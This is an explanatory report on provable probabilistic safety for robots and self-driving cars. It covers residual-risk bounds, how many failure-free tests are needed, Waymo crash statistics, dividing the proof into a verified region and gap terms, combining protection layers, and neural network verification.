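# Provable Probabilistic Safety for Robots: Proving a Limit on Failure Risk and Lowering It in Stages

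## What it means to prove that a robot's failure risk is below a limit

Provable probabilistic safety is an approach to the safety of robots and other machines that run on artificial intelligence. Engineers try to prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of a failure is below a chosen limit, and then try to lower that limit in stages. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) named and outlined the approach. The paper presents it as a middle course between reporting the results of many tests and proving that a robot can never fail.

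In this report, "robot" means any embodied AI system, which is a system that acts in the physical world under the control of an AI model. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, robot arms and humanoid robots. Most robots depend on a neural network that has learned its behaviour from data. Nobody can read a network with millions or billions of parameters line by line, as an engineer can read the control program of a lift. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems*, describe many AI-based robots as "black boxes" that often behave unpredictably. A robot's errors can also be more dangerous than a chatbot's, because a wrong command to a motor moves the machine at once, while a person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it.

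### Residual risk

The basic unit is the scenario, written x, which is one complete course of events that a robot may meet. For a delivery drone, a scenario could be a single flight, including the wind, the state of the battery and a child running onto the landing spot. The function f(x) equals 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 if it does not.

The definition also needs a probability distribution over scenarios, because some are common and others very rare. He and colleagues write it as P(x; φ, π), where φ stands for the robot's behaviour and π for the behaviour of its surroundings. The distribution depends on both because both affect which scenarios occur. For example, a car that brakes late gets into situations it would have avoided by braking early.

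The residual risk is the average of f over this distribution:

residual risk = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π).

Since f is always 0 or 1, this average is the probability that a scenario from real operation ends in failure. If four flights in every million end in a crash, the residual risk is 4 × 10⁻⁶. To account for how severe the damage is, f can measure harm instead, and the same formula gives the expected harm.

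The formula is mostly objective, but people still have to decide what goes into it, including what counts as a failure. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers regardless of who was at fault. A company that counted only the crashes its cars caused would get a lower figure from the same drives. People also have to choose a unit, since a risk of 10⁻⁶ per ten-minute scenario is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The distribution depends on where and how the robot is used, so the same robot can have one residual risk in Phoenix and another in a snowy city.

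### Three kinds of claim

The most familiar claim about a robot's safety is an empirical test result. Waymo reports that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, says these figures cover 271 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from outside the company by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

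Results like these are good evidence of how the cars have done on the trips they made. In the IIHS study, the difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. The overall record can still be good despite a serious weakness in freeway construction zones, because these can make up such a small part of all driving that the weakness barely changes the average.

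Provable deterministic safety, at the other extreme, requires a proof that f(x) = 0 for every scenario x. Its great advantage is that it needs no probability distribution, because how common a scenario is doesn't matter if none ends in failure. But a single counterexample invalidates it. In practice the prover has to exclude some scenarios by assumption, such as pedestrians running faster than a certain speed, and the guarantee doesn't hold when the assumption is false.

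Provable probabilistic safety replaces "no scenario" with a number. The claim is that

E[f(x)] < θ,

where θ, the threshold, is the limit that the engineers have chosen. Failures may happen, provided they are rare enough. To support such a claim the prover must know something about P, or at least be able to draw scenarios from it. The prover must also put a limit on every way in which the estimate could be wrong: too few tests, a simulated robot that behaves differently from the real one, simulated surroundings that differ from the real ones. These limits are what separate a proof from a test report. He and colleagues add a further device, which is to prove that no failure occurs in one set of scenarios and to apply the statistics only to the rest.

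A probabilistic proof alone would not have resolved the concern about the construction zones. Residual risk is an average, like a crash rate, so a robot can meet a low overall limit and still be dangerous in one unusual setting. A regulator worried about that setting has to ask for a separate bound on the risk in scenarios that include it.

### The risk and the confidence in the bound

Any bound that rests on a finite number of tests involves two probabilities, which readers often confuse. In the statement "the residual risk is below one in a million, with 95% confidence", the one in a million limits how often the robot's scenarios end in failure. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the statement. If many teams used the same procedure on many robots, it would give a true bound in at least 95% of cases. Confidence is usually written 1 − δ, so here δ = 0.05. Computer scientists call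 bounds of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The 95% describes how often the method would give a correct limit if the tests were repeated many times. Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, that once the data are in, the interval either contains the true rate or does not. So the statement does not mean that the robot has a 5% chance of failing, or that there is a 95% probability that this particular robot's risk is below one in a million. Calculating a probability for this one robot also requires a judgement of how safe it was likely to be before the tests, which the tests alone cannot supply.

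### How many tests without a failure

The simplest way to bound the failure risk is to run N independent tests and see no failures. How large must N be?

Suppose that the robot is in fact too dangerous, with a residual risk r of at least θ. It passes a single test with probability 1 − r, which is at most 1 − θ. It passes N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − r)^N, which is at most (1 − θ)^N. If the tester picks N so large that

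(1 − θ)^N ≤ δ,

then a robot whose risk is θ or more gets through the whole series with probability δ at most. After N clean tests the tester can therefore declare the risk to be below θ with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for N gives N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ). For small θ that is very nearly ln(1/δ)/θ, and at 95% confidence ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the rule of thumb is N ≈ 3/θ.

For θ = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence, the exact number of tests is 2,995,731. If each test takes ten minutes, one robot would need 57 years of uninterrupted testing. The table gives the approximate number for other choices.

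| Limit on the risk (θ) | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.9 billion |

Raising confidence in a limit on failure risk takes much less extra work than lowering the limit. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes a false bound fifty times rarer but only a little more than doubles the work. Making the limit ten times stricter multiplies the work by ten.

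The rule also rejects many robots whose risk is below the limit. A robot with half the permitted risk would fail 1.5 times on average in 3/θ tests, and its chance of having no failures is about 22%. Even a robot ten times safer than the limit has only about a 74% chance of passing. To be fairly sure of passing, a manufacturer needs either a robot far safer than the limit requires or a longer series of tests that permits a few failures. Permitting one failure raises the number of tests from 3 million to about 4.7 million, and permitting two raises it to about 6.3 million. The tester has to fix the permitted number in advance, because continuing after each failure until the figures look right means the result no longer has 95% confidence.

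The arithmetic is valid only if the tests are independent, the scenarios come from the same distribution as real use, the robot stays the same throughout, and somebody notices every failure.

### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to self-driving cars in what became the standard example, treating each mile as a test. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

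Failure rates for more common events take much less driving to test. To show that they match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury. The same fleet could do that in two months.

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they are enough only if no one dies. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were in fact 20% better than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the fleet of 100 about 500 years. If they were only 5% better, they would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, developers cannot establish safety by driving alone before the cars go on sale.

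Ten years later, distance is no longer the obstacle. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would take less than a year and a half to drive 275 million. But Waymo has driven these miles with the public on board and on the road around its cars, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before doing so. Waymo's cars have also had serious crashes. The company says its 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had about three.

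With three events in 271 million miles, the same statistics put the rate below about 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, against roughly 21 for the human drivers in the comparison. This is a strong result, but it holds only if the cars and their use stayed the same throughout, and they did not. Waymo's June 2026 analysis, for example, included Atlanta for the first time. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on the same assumption. Strigini thinks Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is distance without accidents, but points out that the inference depends on the system and its use staying the same. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its software every few weeks has a new robot after each update and has to start counting miles again.

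### Two obstacles

He et al. identify one obstacle to proving safety outright, without statistics, and another to collecting enough data to make the statistics easy.

The curse of dimensionality, the way possibilities multiply as the number of variables grows, blocks the outright proof. Suppose that 20 quantities describe a street crossing (positions, speeds, the light, the grip of the road) and that each can take ten values. That makes 10²⁰ combinations. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years, and each additional quantity would multiply the time by ten. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving properties of programs and machines, can reduce this work by treating whole sets of cases at once. Even so, the time to verify a neural network can grow exponentially with its size, and a complicated environment makes the problem larger still.

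The failures that matter almost never appear in the data, a problem known as the curse of rarity. According to He and colleagues, robots in safety-critical work often need failure rates below 10⁻⁶, while earlier research on learning from rare cases mostly dealt with rates above 10⁻³. A million recorded scenarios from a robot with a risk of 10⁻⁶ contain, on average, one failure, which gives testers very little data for estimating the risk and developers very little for training the robot to avoid the failure. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, notes that standard testing can spend most of its budget on uneventful runs. The problem grows as robots become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

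The two obstacles also make each other worse. To keep the proof manageable, an engineer has to simplify the model by dropping variables or assuming that other people behave predictably, and these simplifications are most likely to remove the unusual combinations of conditions that cause accidents. If the engineer instead widens the model until it is certain to cover every unusual case, they have to treat many harmless situations as dangerous, and the resulting bound is valid but too high to be useful.

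### Where the idea came from

The first people to face this problem directly worked on aircraft software. A system whose failure could bring down an airliner must usually have a failure rate of around 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower. By the rule above, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years with one copy of the system. In the early 1990s Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software at this level by testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued differently but reached a similar conclusion. An engineer who knows little about a system beforehand, and has seen it run for a certain time without failure, can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. Evidence for very low risks therefore has to come partly from sources other than counting successes.

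One such source was quantitative verification, also known as probabilistic model checking. An engineer writes down every state that the system and its surroundings can be in, along with the probability of each step from one state to another, and a program computes or bounds the probability of reaching a bad state. The best-known example is PRISM, a tool by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker. The method gives probabilistic guarantees only about the model as written, and He and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a model for a busy street. They prefer an implicit model, which is a simulator trained on data to produce realistic scenarios without anyone having to state the probability of each. Such a simulator is easier to build for a complicated environment but harder to inspect, so the proof must also bound the difference between the simulator and the world.

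As learned models spread, researchers took up the question for AI in general. In 2023 Saddek Bensalem and colleagues asked what guarantee is achievable for safety-critical systems with learned parts, and settled on a statistical one. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a model of the world, a specification of safe behaviour, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification within that model. In June 2025, He and colleagues posted their own article, which they have since revised. Much of it synthesises this earlier work. They add a focus on physical machines, a way of dividing the total error into parts, and the idea of a limit that comes down over time. The article is a roadmap and does not certify any actual robot.

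He and colleagues take care to distinguish their proposal from quantitative risk assessment, which industries such as shipping and food production have long used. In such an assessment, an analyst lists the events that could start an accident, diagrams how each could lead to disaster, and assigns probabilities to the steps from past experience and expert judgement. Critics object that different experts, using different methods, arrive at different figures for the same system. He and colleagues want an objective target, such as the crash rate per mile, and an objective method, which is to sample scenarios from a model that matches the real distribution.

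The contrast is fair for the sampling step, since a sampled failure rate does not depend on who runs the sampling. But people must still use judgement to decide what counts as a failure, which data should train the simulator and whether the simulator is good enough. The advantage of the probabilistic proof is that its makers must state these decisions as assumptions, which others can challenge.

In the article's title, He and colleagues use "scalable" to describe systems that can work in many complicated environments, unlike a caged robot that repeats one movement. The term does not refer to the number of robots, which also affects how many failures to expect. If 10,000 robots each go through 100 scenarios a day at a residual risk of 10⁻⁶ per scenario, the operator should expect an average of one failure a day.

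## How the proof is divided into parts

He and colleagues split the claim E[f(x)] < θ in two, so that engineers can use formal proof where it works and statistics everywhere else. Formal methods cope well with scenarios that an engineer can describe exactly, such as following another car on a dry road within a known range of speeds. They cope badly with a street full of people. The verified region, Ω (omega), is the set of scenarios in which formal methods have proved that no failure occurs. The divided claim is:

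f(x) = 0 for every scenario x in Ω, and the risk from scenarios outside Ω is below θ.

The risk from outside Ω is the probability that a scenario from real operation lies outside Ω and ends in failure. Scenarios inside Ω add nothing to the residual risk, so if both statements are true, the whole residual risk is below θ.

An engineer has to define Ω by conditions that somebody can check without knowing how the scenario ends, such as the weather, the speeds or whether other drivers obey the traffic rules. Defining Ω as "all scenarios that end well" would make the statement about Ω true by definition and therefore useless.

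He and colleagues aim to maximise the "area" of Ω. They suggest describing scenarios by a few meaningful features instead of by raw data, which makes the proof easier but may leave out some unusual cases. Engineers can also use the scenarios that fail verification to adjust the method until it covers more. However, the residual risk depends on the probability that a scenario falls in Ω, not on Ω's area. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) expresses a crash rate as the volume of dangerous scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a proof for every combination of speed and distance on empty desert roads could cover an enormous number of scenarios but hardly any of a city taxi's trips.

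### The four terms of the bound

Most tests outside Ω take place in simulation. Their results can differ from the real risk because the number of tests is finite (sampling error), because the simulated robot behaves differently from the real one (the behaviour gap), or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones (the environment gap). He and colleagues combine all three in one inequality, Theorem 1, which takes only a few lines to derive.

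Let m be the share of tests that ended in failure. Then take three true failure rates, each counting only failures outside Ω:

- R₁, for the simulated robot in simulated surroundings;
- R₂, for the real robot in simulated surroundings;
- R₃, for the real robot in real surroundings, which is the risk that the engineers want to bound.

It is always true that

R₃ = m + (R₁ − m) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂),

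because everything on the right except R₃ cancels. Replacing each bracket with its absolute value can only make the right-hand side larger. This is the triangle inequality, and it gives

R₃ ≤ m + |R₁ − m| + |R₂ − R₁| + |R₃ − R₂|.

If the sum on the right is below θ, the real risk is too.

| Term | Difference | What engineers can know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | none (m itself) | They count it |
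| Sampling error | R₁ and m | Statistics can limit it, at a stated confidence, and more tests make it smaller |
| Behaviour gap | R₂ and R₁ | It depends on the real robot, so simulation alone cannot reveal it |
| Environment gap | R₃ and R₂ | It depends on the real world, and contains the unknown R₃ |

The inequality does not provide any of these numbers. Anyone who could calculate the environment gap exactly would already know R₃ and would not need the theorem. In practice, engineers need an upper limit on each gap from another source, such as a comparison of simulated and real recordings. Finding these limits is a hard and partly open problem, according to He and colleagues.

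He and colleagues suggest the central limit theorem as a straightforward way to bound the sampling error. The usual interval based on that theorem takes its width from the variation in the data, so if the tests produce no failures, the width is zero and the risk appears to be exactly zero. For rare failures, an exact method is safer, such as the rule of 3/θ tests or the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends that rule to runs with some failures.

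The four terms must add up to no more than θ. For θ = 10⁻⁶, 3 million tests without a failure are enough only if both gaps are zero. A team that reserves half of θ for the gaps needs 6 million tests. It must also show that the two gaps total less than 5 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that the simulator's failure rate matches the real one to within five failures in ten million scenarios. The chances of error also add up, so if the limits on the sampling error and the two gaps each hold with 99% confidence, all three hold together with at least 97% confidence.

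The absolute values make the bound higher than it has to be. Suppose the simulated surroundings match the real ones exactly, but the simulated robot fails in eight of every ten million scenarios and the real one fails in four. The behaviour gap is then four in ten million, and the theorem gives a bound of twelve in ten million. That is above a limit of one in a million, although the real robot is well within it. An engineer who can show that the simulated robot fails at least as often as the real one can drop the behaviour gap from the sum.

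### How much the verified region helps

Splitting off Ω can reduce only the sampling error in the estimate of the residual risk. Because f(x) = 0 throughout Ω, scenarios in Ω contribute nothing to the behaviour gap or the environment gap, so both gaps stay the same size whether or not the engineer splits Ω off. He and colleagues conclude in Theorem 2 that the split reduces the overall error, but their proof supports only the narrower conclusion.

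He et al. argue that the gaps should at least be easier to control, since engineers only have to model the scenarios outside Ω. That is plausible, but those scenarios are mostly the unusual ones, which have the least data for building or checking a simulator.

The proof also overstates the reduction in sampling error. It treats n tests outside Ω as equivalent to a larger number drawn from all scenarios, and concludes that the error is strictly smaller because the sample is larger. But a larger sample doesn't always have a smaller error. If neither sample contains a failure, which is the most likely result when the robot is very safe, both estimates are zero and equally wrong. A small sample can also be more accurate than a large one by luck. If the true rate is one in a million, a million tests with exactly one failure give a perfect estimate, while 100 million tests with 90 failures give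 one that is slightly too low.

The correct statement is that testing only outside Ω reduces the variance, which measures how widely the estimates would scatter if someone repeated the whole series of tests many times. Let q be the probability that a scenario lies outside Ω, and r the failure rate in the simulation. With n tests drawn from all scenarios, the variance of the estimate is r(1 − r)/n. With n tests drawn only from outside Ω, and the observed failure rate multiplied by q, it is r(q − r)/n. When failures are rare, the second variance is almost exactly q times the first. If 1% of scenarios lie outside Ω, the variance falls to about a hundredth and the typical error to about a tenth.

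### Counting the tests

Tests drawn only from outside Ω measure how often the robot fails there, so the engineer has to multiply that rate by q to get its contribution to the overall risk. If the robot fails in 30 out of a million such tests and q is 1%, its failure rate outside Ω is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the residual risk.

He and colleagues include this factor in their supplement but leave it out of Theorem 1. Putting the unscaled 3 × 10⁻⁵ into the printed formula would still give a valid bound, because the inequality holds for any number m, but the bound would be about 200 times too high. Scaling can be avoided by drawing scenarios from the whole distribution, running only those outside Ω, and dividing the failures by the total number drawn.

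The same issue arises whenever testers concentrate on difficult situations. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that such testing needs a proper statistical basis that uses the probability of failure per scenario. In their models, neither testing by scenario nor by distance is always better.

If q is 1% and θ is 10⁻⁶, the robot may fail in at most one in 10,000 of the scenarios outside Ω. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29,956 tests without a failure, compared with 2,995,731 if nothing is proved in advance. The table gives rounded figures for other values of q, assuming both gaps are zero.

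| Share of scenarios outside Ω (q) | Tests without a failure | Time for one robot, at ten minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million | 57 years |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 28 years |
| 10% | 300,000 | 5.7 years |
| 1% | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 weeks |

Proving half of all scenarios safe saves only half the tests. The number of tests falls much further when Ω covers nearly everything the robot normally encounters.

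The calculation assumes that q, the chance of leaving Ω, is known. In their proof, He and colleagues suppose that q is approximately the same in simulation as in reality. If it is 1% in simulation but 3% in reality, 30,000 clean tests support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁶. q is much easier to measure than the failure rate, because leaving Ω is fairly common. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 recorded real scenarios lie outside Ω. To keep 95% confidence overall, the engineer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in q and 2.5% in the tests. The upper limit on q is then about 1.2%, and the number of clean tests needed to support a limit of 10⁻⁶ rises from 30,000 to about 45,000.

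The saving also depends on being able to produce scenarios outside Ω on demand, in a simulator or on a test track. In ordinary use, a robot would have to go through about 3 million scenarios to meet 30,000 outside Ω. The split also does not make it easier for a good robot to pass. A robot with half the permitted risk still has only about a 22% chance of finishing without a failure, because the remaining tests are fewer but harder.

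### A tool that combines proof and testing

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines proof and testing in this way for simulated machines. Engineers divide the machine into components and write a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees and under what conditions. They can support each contract with a formal proof, tests or an explicit assumption, and the tool combines the results into a bound for the whole machine.

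One of their examples is a car that brakes automatically behind another car. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera's reading is. These conditions cover 35% of the scenarios, and the tool uses its whole testing budget on the other 65%.

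After eight hours of testing, the tool showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenarios, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees, both at 99.8% confidence. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a better bound than eight hours without them. One percentage point of the remaining 5.41% comes from the assumption that full braking slows the car enough at least 99% of the time.

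The other example is a drone flying along a wall in the wind. The proof covers the 53% of scenarios with good satellite reception and light wind. With the proof, eight hours of testing gave a safety bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, at 99.9% confidence. This lowered the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%. A drop of roughly half is expected, because only 47% of scenarios are left to simulate and the same computer time covers about twice as many of them.

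The tool also works without a value for q. It draws scenarios from the whole distribution, counts those in the proved part as successes without simulating them, and applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to the total. This saves time only if the tool can determine from the start of a scenario whether the proof applies. Reception quality meets this condition in the drone example because the simulation sets it at the start of each flight.

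Both bounds are still far from one failure in a million. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work, so their results cover the proof inside Ω and the sampling error, but neither of the two gaps.

Writing the proofs may soon be less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand. For the drone, a problem of similar complexity, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. The tool generates the statements to be proved and the proof language Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the AI cannot pass as a valid proof. The engineers still have to make sure that the contracts describe the machine correctly.

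### Model, physical and system levels

He and colleagues also divide the work into three levels, according to where in the robot it takes place. At the model level, developers try to make the AI model itself safe through its design and training. At the physical level, engineers limit the robot's motion from outside the model, for example with control barrier functions. At the system level, testers measure the failures that remain when the complete robot operates in its environment. The article compares the three levels to how societies keep people safe: moral education, physical restrictions on behaviour, and punishment of illegal acts.

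In the framework, work at the model and physical levels is supposed to prove that no failure occurs inside Ω, and work at the system level is supposed to bound the risk outside it. The physical level fits this scheme well because a proof about motion holds under stated assumptions, such as a maximum speed for pedestrians. Scenarios that break the assumptions fall outside Ω, so work at the system level has to bound their risk.

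The model level fits less well. Some of its methods can prove, for example, that a network's outputs stay within certain limits for a given range of inputs. But much of the work involves training the model on examples of good and bad behaviour, which makes failures less frequent without ruling them out in any set of scenarios. This training adds no scenarios to Ω, but it lowers the failure rate in tests outside Ω.

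### Combining several layers of protection

Most robots have more than one layer of protection, and engineers want to calculate the overall risk from figures for each layer. The right calculation depends on whether the robot fails when any one layer fails or only when all of them do.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, analyse the case in which a robot counts as safe only if every layer's guarantee holds. Their example is a care-home robot, directed by a language model, that visits residents and brings them water. A user layer checks that the robot's plan follows its instructions and the home's rules. An operational layer checks that the robot is certified for its current surroundings. A functional layer controls speed, force and distance while the robot moves. Each layer relies on the guarantee of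 the one before it.

The chain rule of probability then gives

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given that the user layer held) × P(functional layer holds, given that both others held).

The formula is exact and does not assume independence. With the paper's illustrative figures, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Multiplying the layers' unconditional success rates, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, gives 0.787. The conditional rates are higher in this example because the user layer removes some plans that would have caused trouble later. Nothing guarantees this in practice. One poor layer also limits the result. If the operational layer's unconditional rate falls to 0.75, the result drops to 0.714, and raising both other factors to 0.99 brings it back to only about 0.77.

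If an engineer knows only the unconditional rates, adding up the failure rates gives a bound that is always valid: 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77. The paper also proposes a tighter lower bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together and comes to 0.830. This one is wrong. By the paper's own calculation from the same inputs, the exact value is 0.826, and a lower bound cannot exceed the exact value. Adding back all three pairs treats scenarios in which all three layers fail as if they were safe. Adding back only two of the pairs gives a valid bound of 0.81. (The exact value differs from the 0.857 above because the paper's two sets of illustrative figures could not both be true of one robot.)

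The other case is that of layers that back each other up. If a motion limiter can stop a dangerous command from the AI model, there is an accident only when the model gives such a command and the limiter also misses it. Here the chain rule applies to the misses:

P(accident) = P(layer 1 misses) × P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 missed) × P(layer 3 misses, given that both others missed).

Dividing the proof this way makes it possible to show a very low accident risk with few tests per layer, but some of the test cases are rare. If each of the three layers has a conditional miss rate of 1%, the accident risk is one in a million. Showing that a layer's rate is at most 1% takes a little over 400 tests without a miss, even at the stricter confidence level needed for 95% confidence in all three results together. However, testers must try the third layer on cases that the other two have missed.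 Those make up one scenario in 10,000, so collecting 400 of them in normal operation would take about 4 million scenarios. Engineers can create such cases artificially, but then they have to show that the artificial cases resemble the natural ones.

Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, each measured over all dangerous scenarios, gives the correct overall miss rate only if the misses are independent. Suppose each layer misses 1% of dangers, and half of those misses occur because low sun blinds all three layers at once. The chance that all three miss is then at least 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the product of the separate rates.

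The size of such effects depends on the machine. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated self-driving cars whose driving software fails more often after the sensors miss a hazard. In some experiments, the researchers set the software's failure rate at 10⁻³ after a miss and at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ when the sensors worked. Multiplying the sensors' miss rate by the lower software failure rate would make the joint failure look 100 to 1,000 times rarer than it is.

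Redundant sensors raise the same problem. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), independence is a reasonable assumption when sunlight blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected. The assumption can fail when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, or when a calibration error shifts the measurements while every sensor still appears healthy. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) would let engineers set a lower testing target for each redundant channel, but only if they first either verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistical model.

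Shared failures can therefore raise or lower the overall risk, depending on how the layers are arranged. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a numerical example with two steps that each go wrong about 5% of the time and tend to go wrong together. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 15% lower than if they were independent, while the chance that both do is 6.7 times higher. Bensalem and colleagues write that bounds which assume independence become too pessimistic when layers share a language model and fail together. This is true of their care-home robot, where any broken layer counts as a failure. When layers back each other up, assuming independence is dangerous because it underestimates the risk.

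Bensalem and colleagues do not consider their formulas ready to certify real robots. Each step a language model takes depends on the steps before it, so the standard statistics for independent tests do not apply. No existing method handles this dependence in combination with different kinds of layers and a shared model.

### Is it as reliable as a deterministic proof?

He and colleagues argue that their framework can give a reliable guarantee because it accounts for errors in the simulated robot, the simulated surroundings and the statistics. In one respect it is more open than a deterministic proof, which usually assumes that its mathematical model matches the real machine. The probabilistic framework includes the difference between model and machine as an explicit term outside Ω, so others can ask for evidence about it.

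The probabilistic proof is weaker in other respects. It permits failures up to θ, and it has up to a δ chance of giving a false bound even when all its assumptions are true. Its reliability also depends on the limits for the two gaps, which engineers have to estimate from real-world data.

The framework is also vulnerable to errors inside Ω. The terms in Theorem 1 cover only scenarios outside Ω, so if the formal proof used a wrong model of the brakes, the sum would not reflect the mistake. Suppose the mistake makes the robot fail in one out of every 100,000 scenarios in Ω, and Ω covers 99% of operation. The real risk is then at least 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times the limit of one in a million, and no number of tests outside Ω would reveal it. It is sensible to test inside Ω as well, but this can find only fairly large errors. Running 30,000 tests there gives about a 95% chance of exposing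 a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 scenarios, but only about a 3% chance if the fault causes one in a million.

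## Making and checking a safer AI model

A robot's AI model turns inputs, such as camera images and an instruction, into outputs, such as motor commands. Neural network verification means trying to prove that the output has a certain property for every input in a certain set. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the speed command stays below 1.5 metres per second whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges.

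Such a proof covers a single decision, but a scenario contains thousands of decisions, and the robot and its surroundings move between them. A robot that never exceeds 1.5 metres per second can still roll into someone. Engineers therefore have to combine the proof about the network with a model of how the robot and its surroundings move before they can place a scenario in the verified region Ω.

### Verifying a two-neuron network by hand

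A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A verifier starts with the range of each input, calculates a range for each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the output. These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide.

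Suppose a small robot has to drive back to a line on the floor. Its distance from the line is d, between −1 and 1 metre, with negative values to the left. The network has two neurons, and their sum is the speed v in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, d), h₂ = max(0, −d), v = h₁ + h₂.

The engineer wants to prove that v never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can take any value from 0 to 1, so the simplest bound on v is 1 + 1 = 2, which is too high. The bound is loose because both neurons could reach 1 at the same time only if the robot were on both sides of the line.

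One remedy is branching, which splits the inputs into cases. If d is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and v is at most 1. If d is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and v is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

The other remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. For d between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + d)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − d)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, d cancels, giving v ≤ 1 without branching. The best tools use straight-line bounds first and branch where these are still too loose.

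If the engineer had asked the tool to prove that v ≤ 0.9, it would have found a counterexample such as d = 0.95. On a larger network, the tool may run out of time. Each neuron whose sum can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce more than a quadrillion cases.

### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 sets of problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The year before, seven tools competed on 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.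 Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

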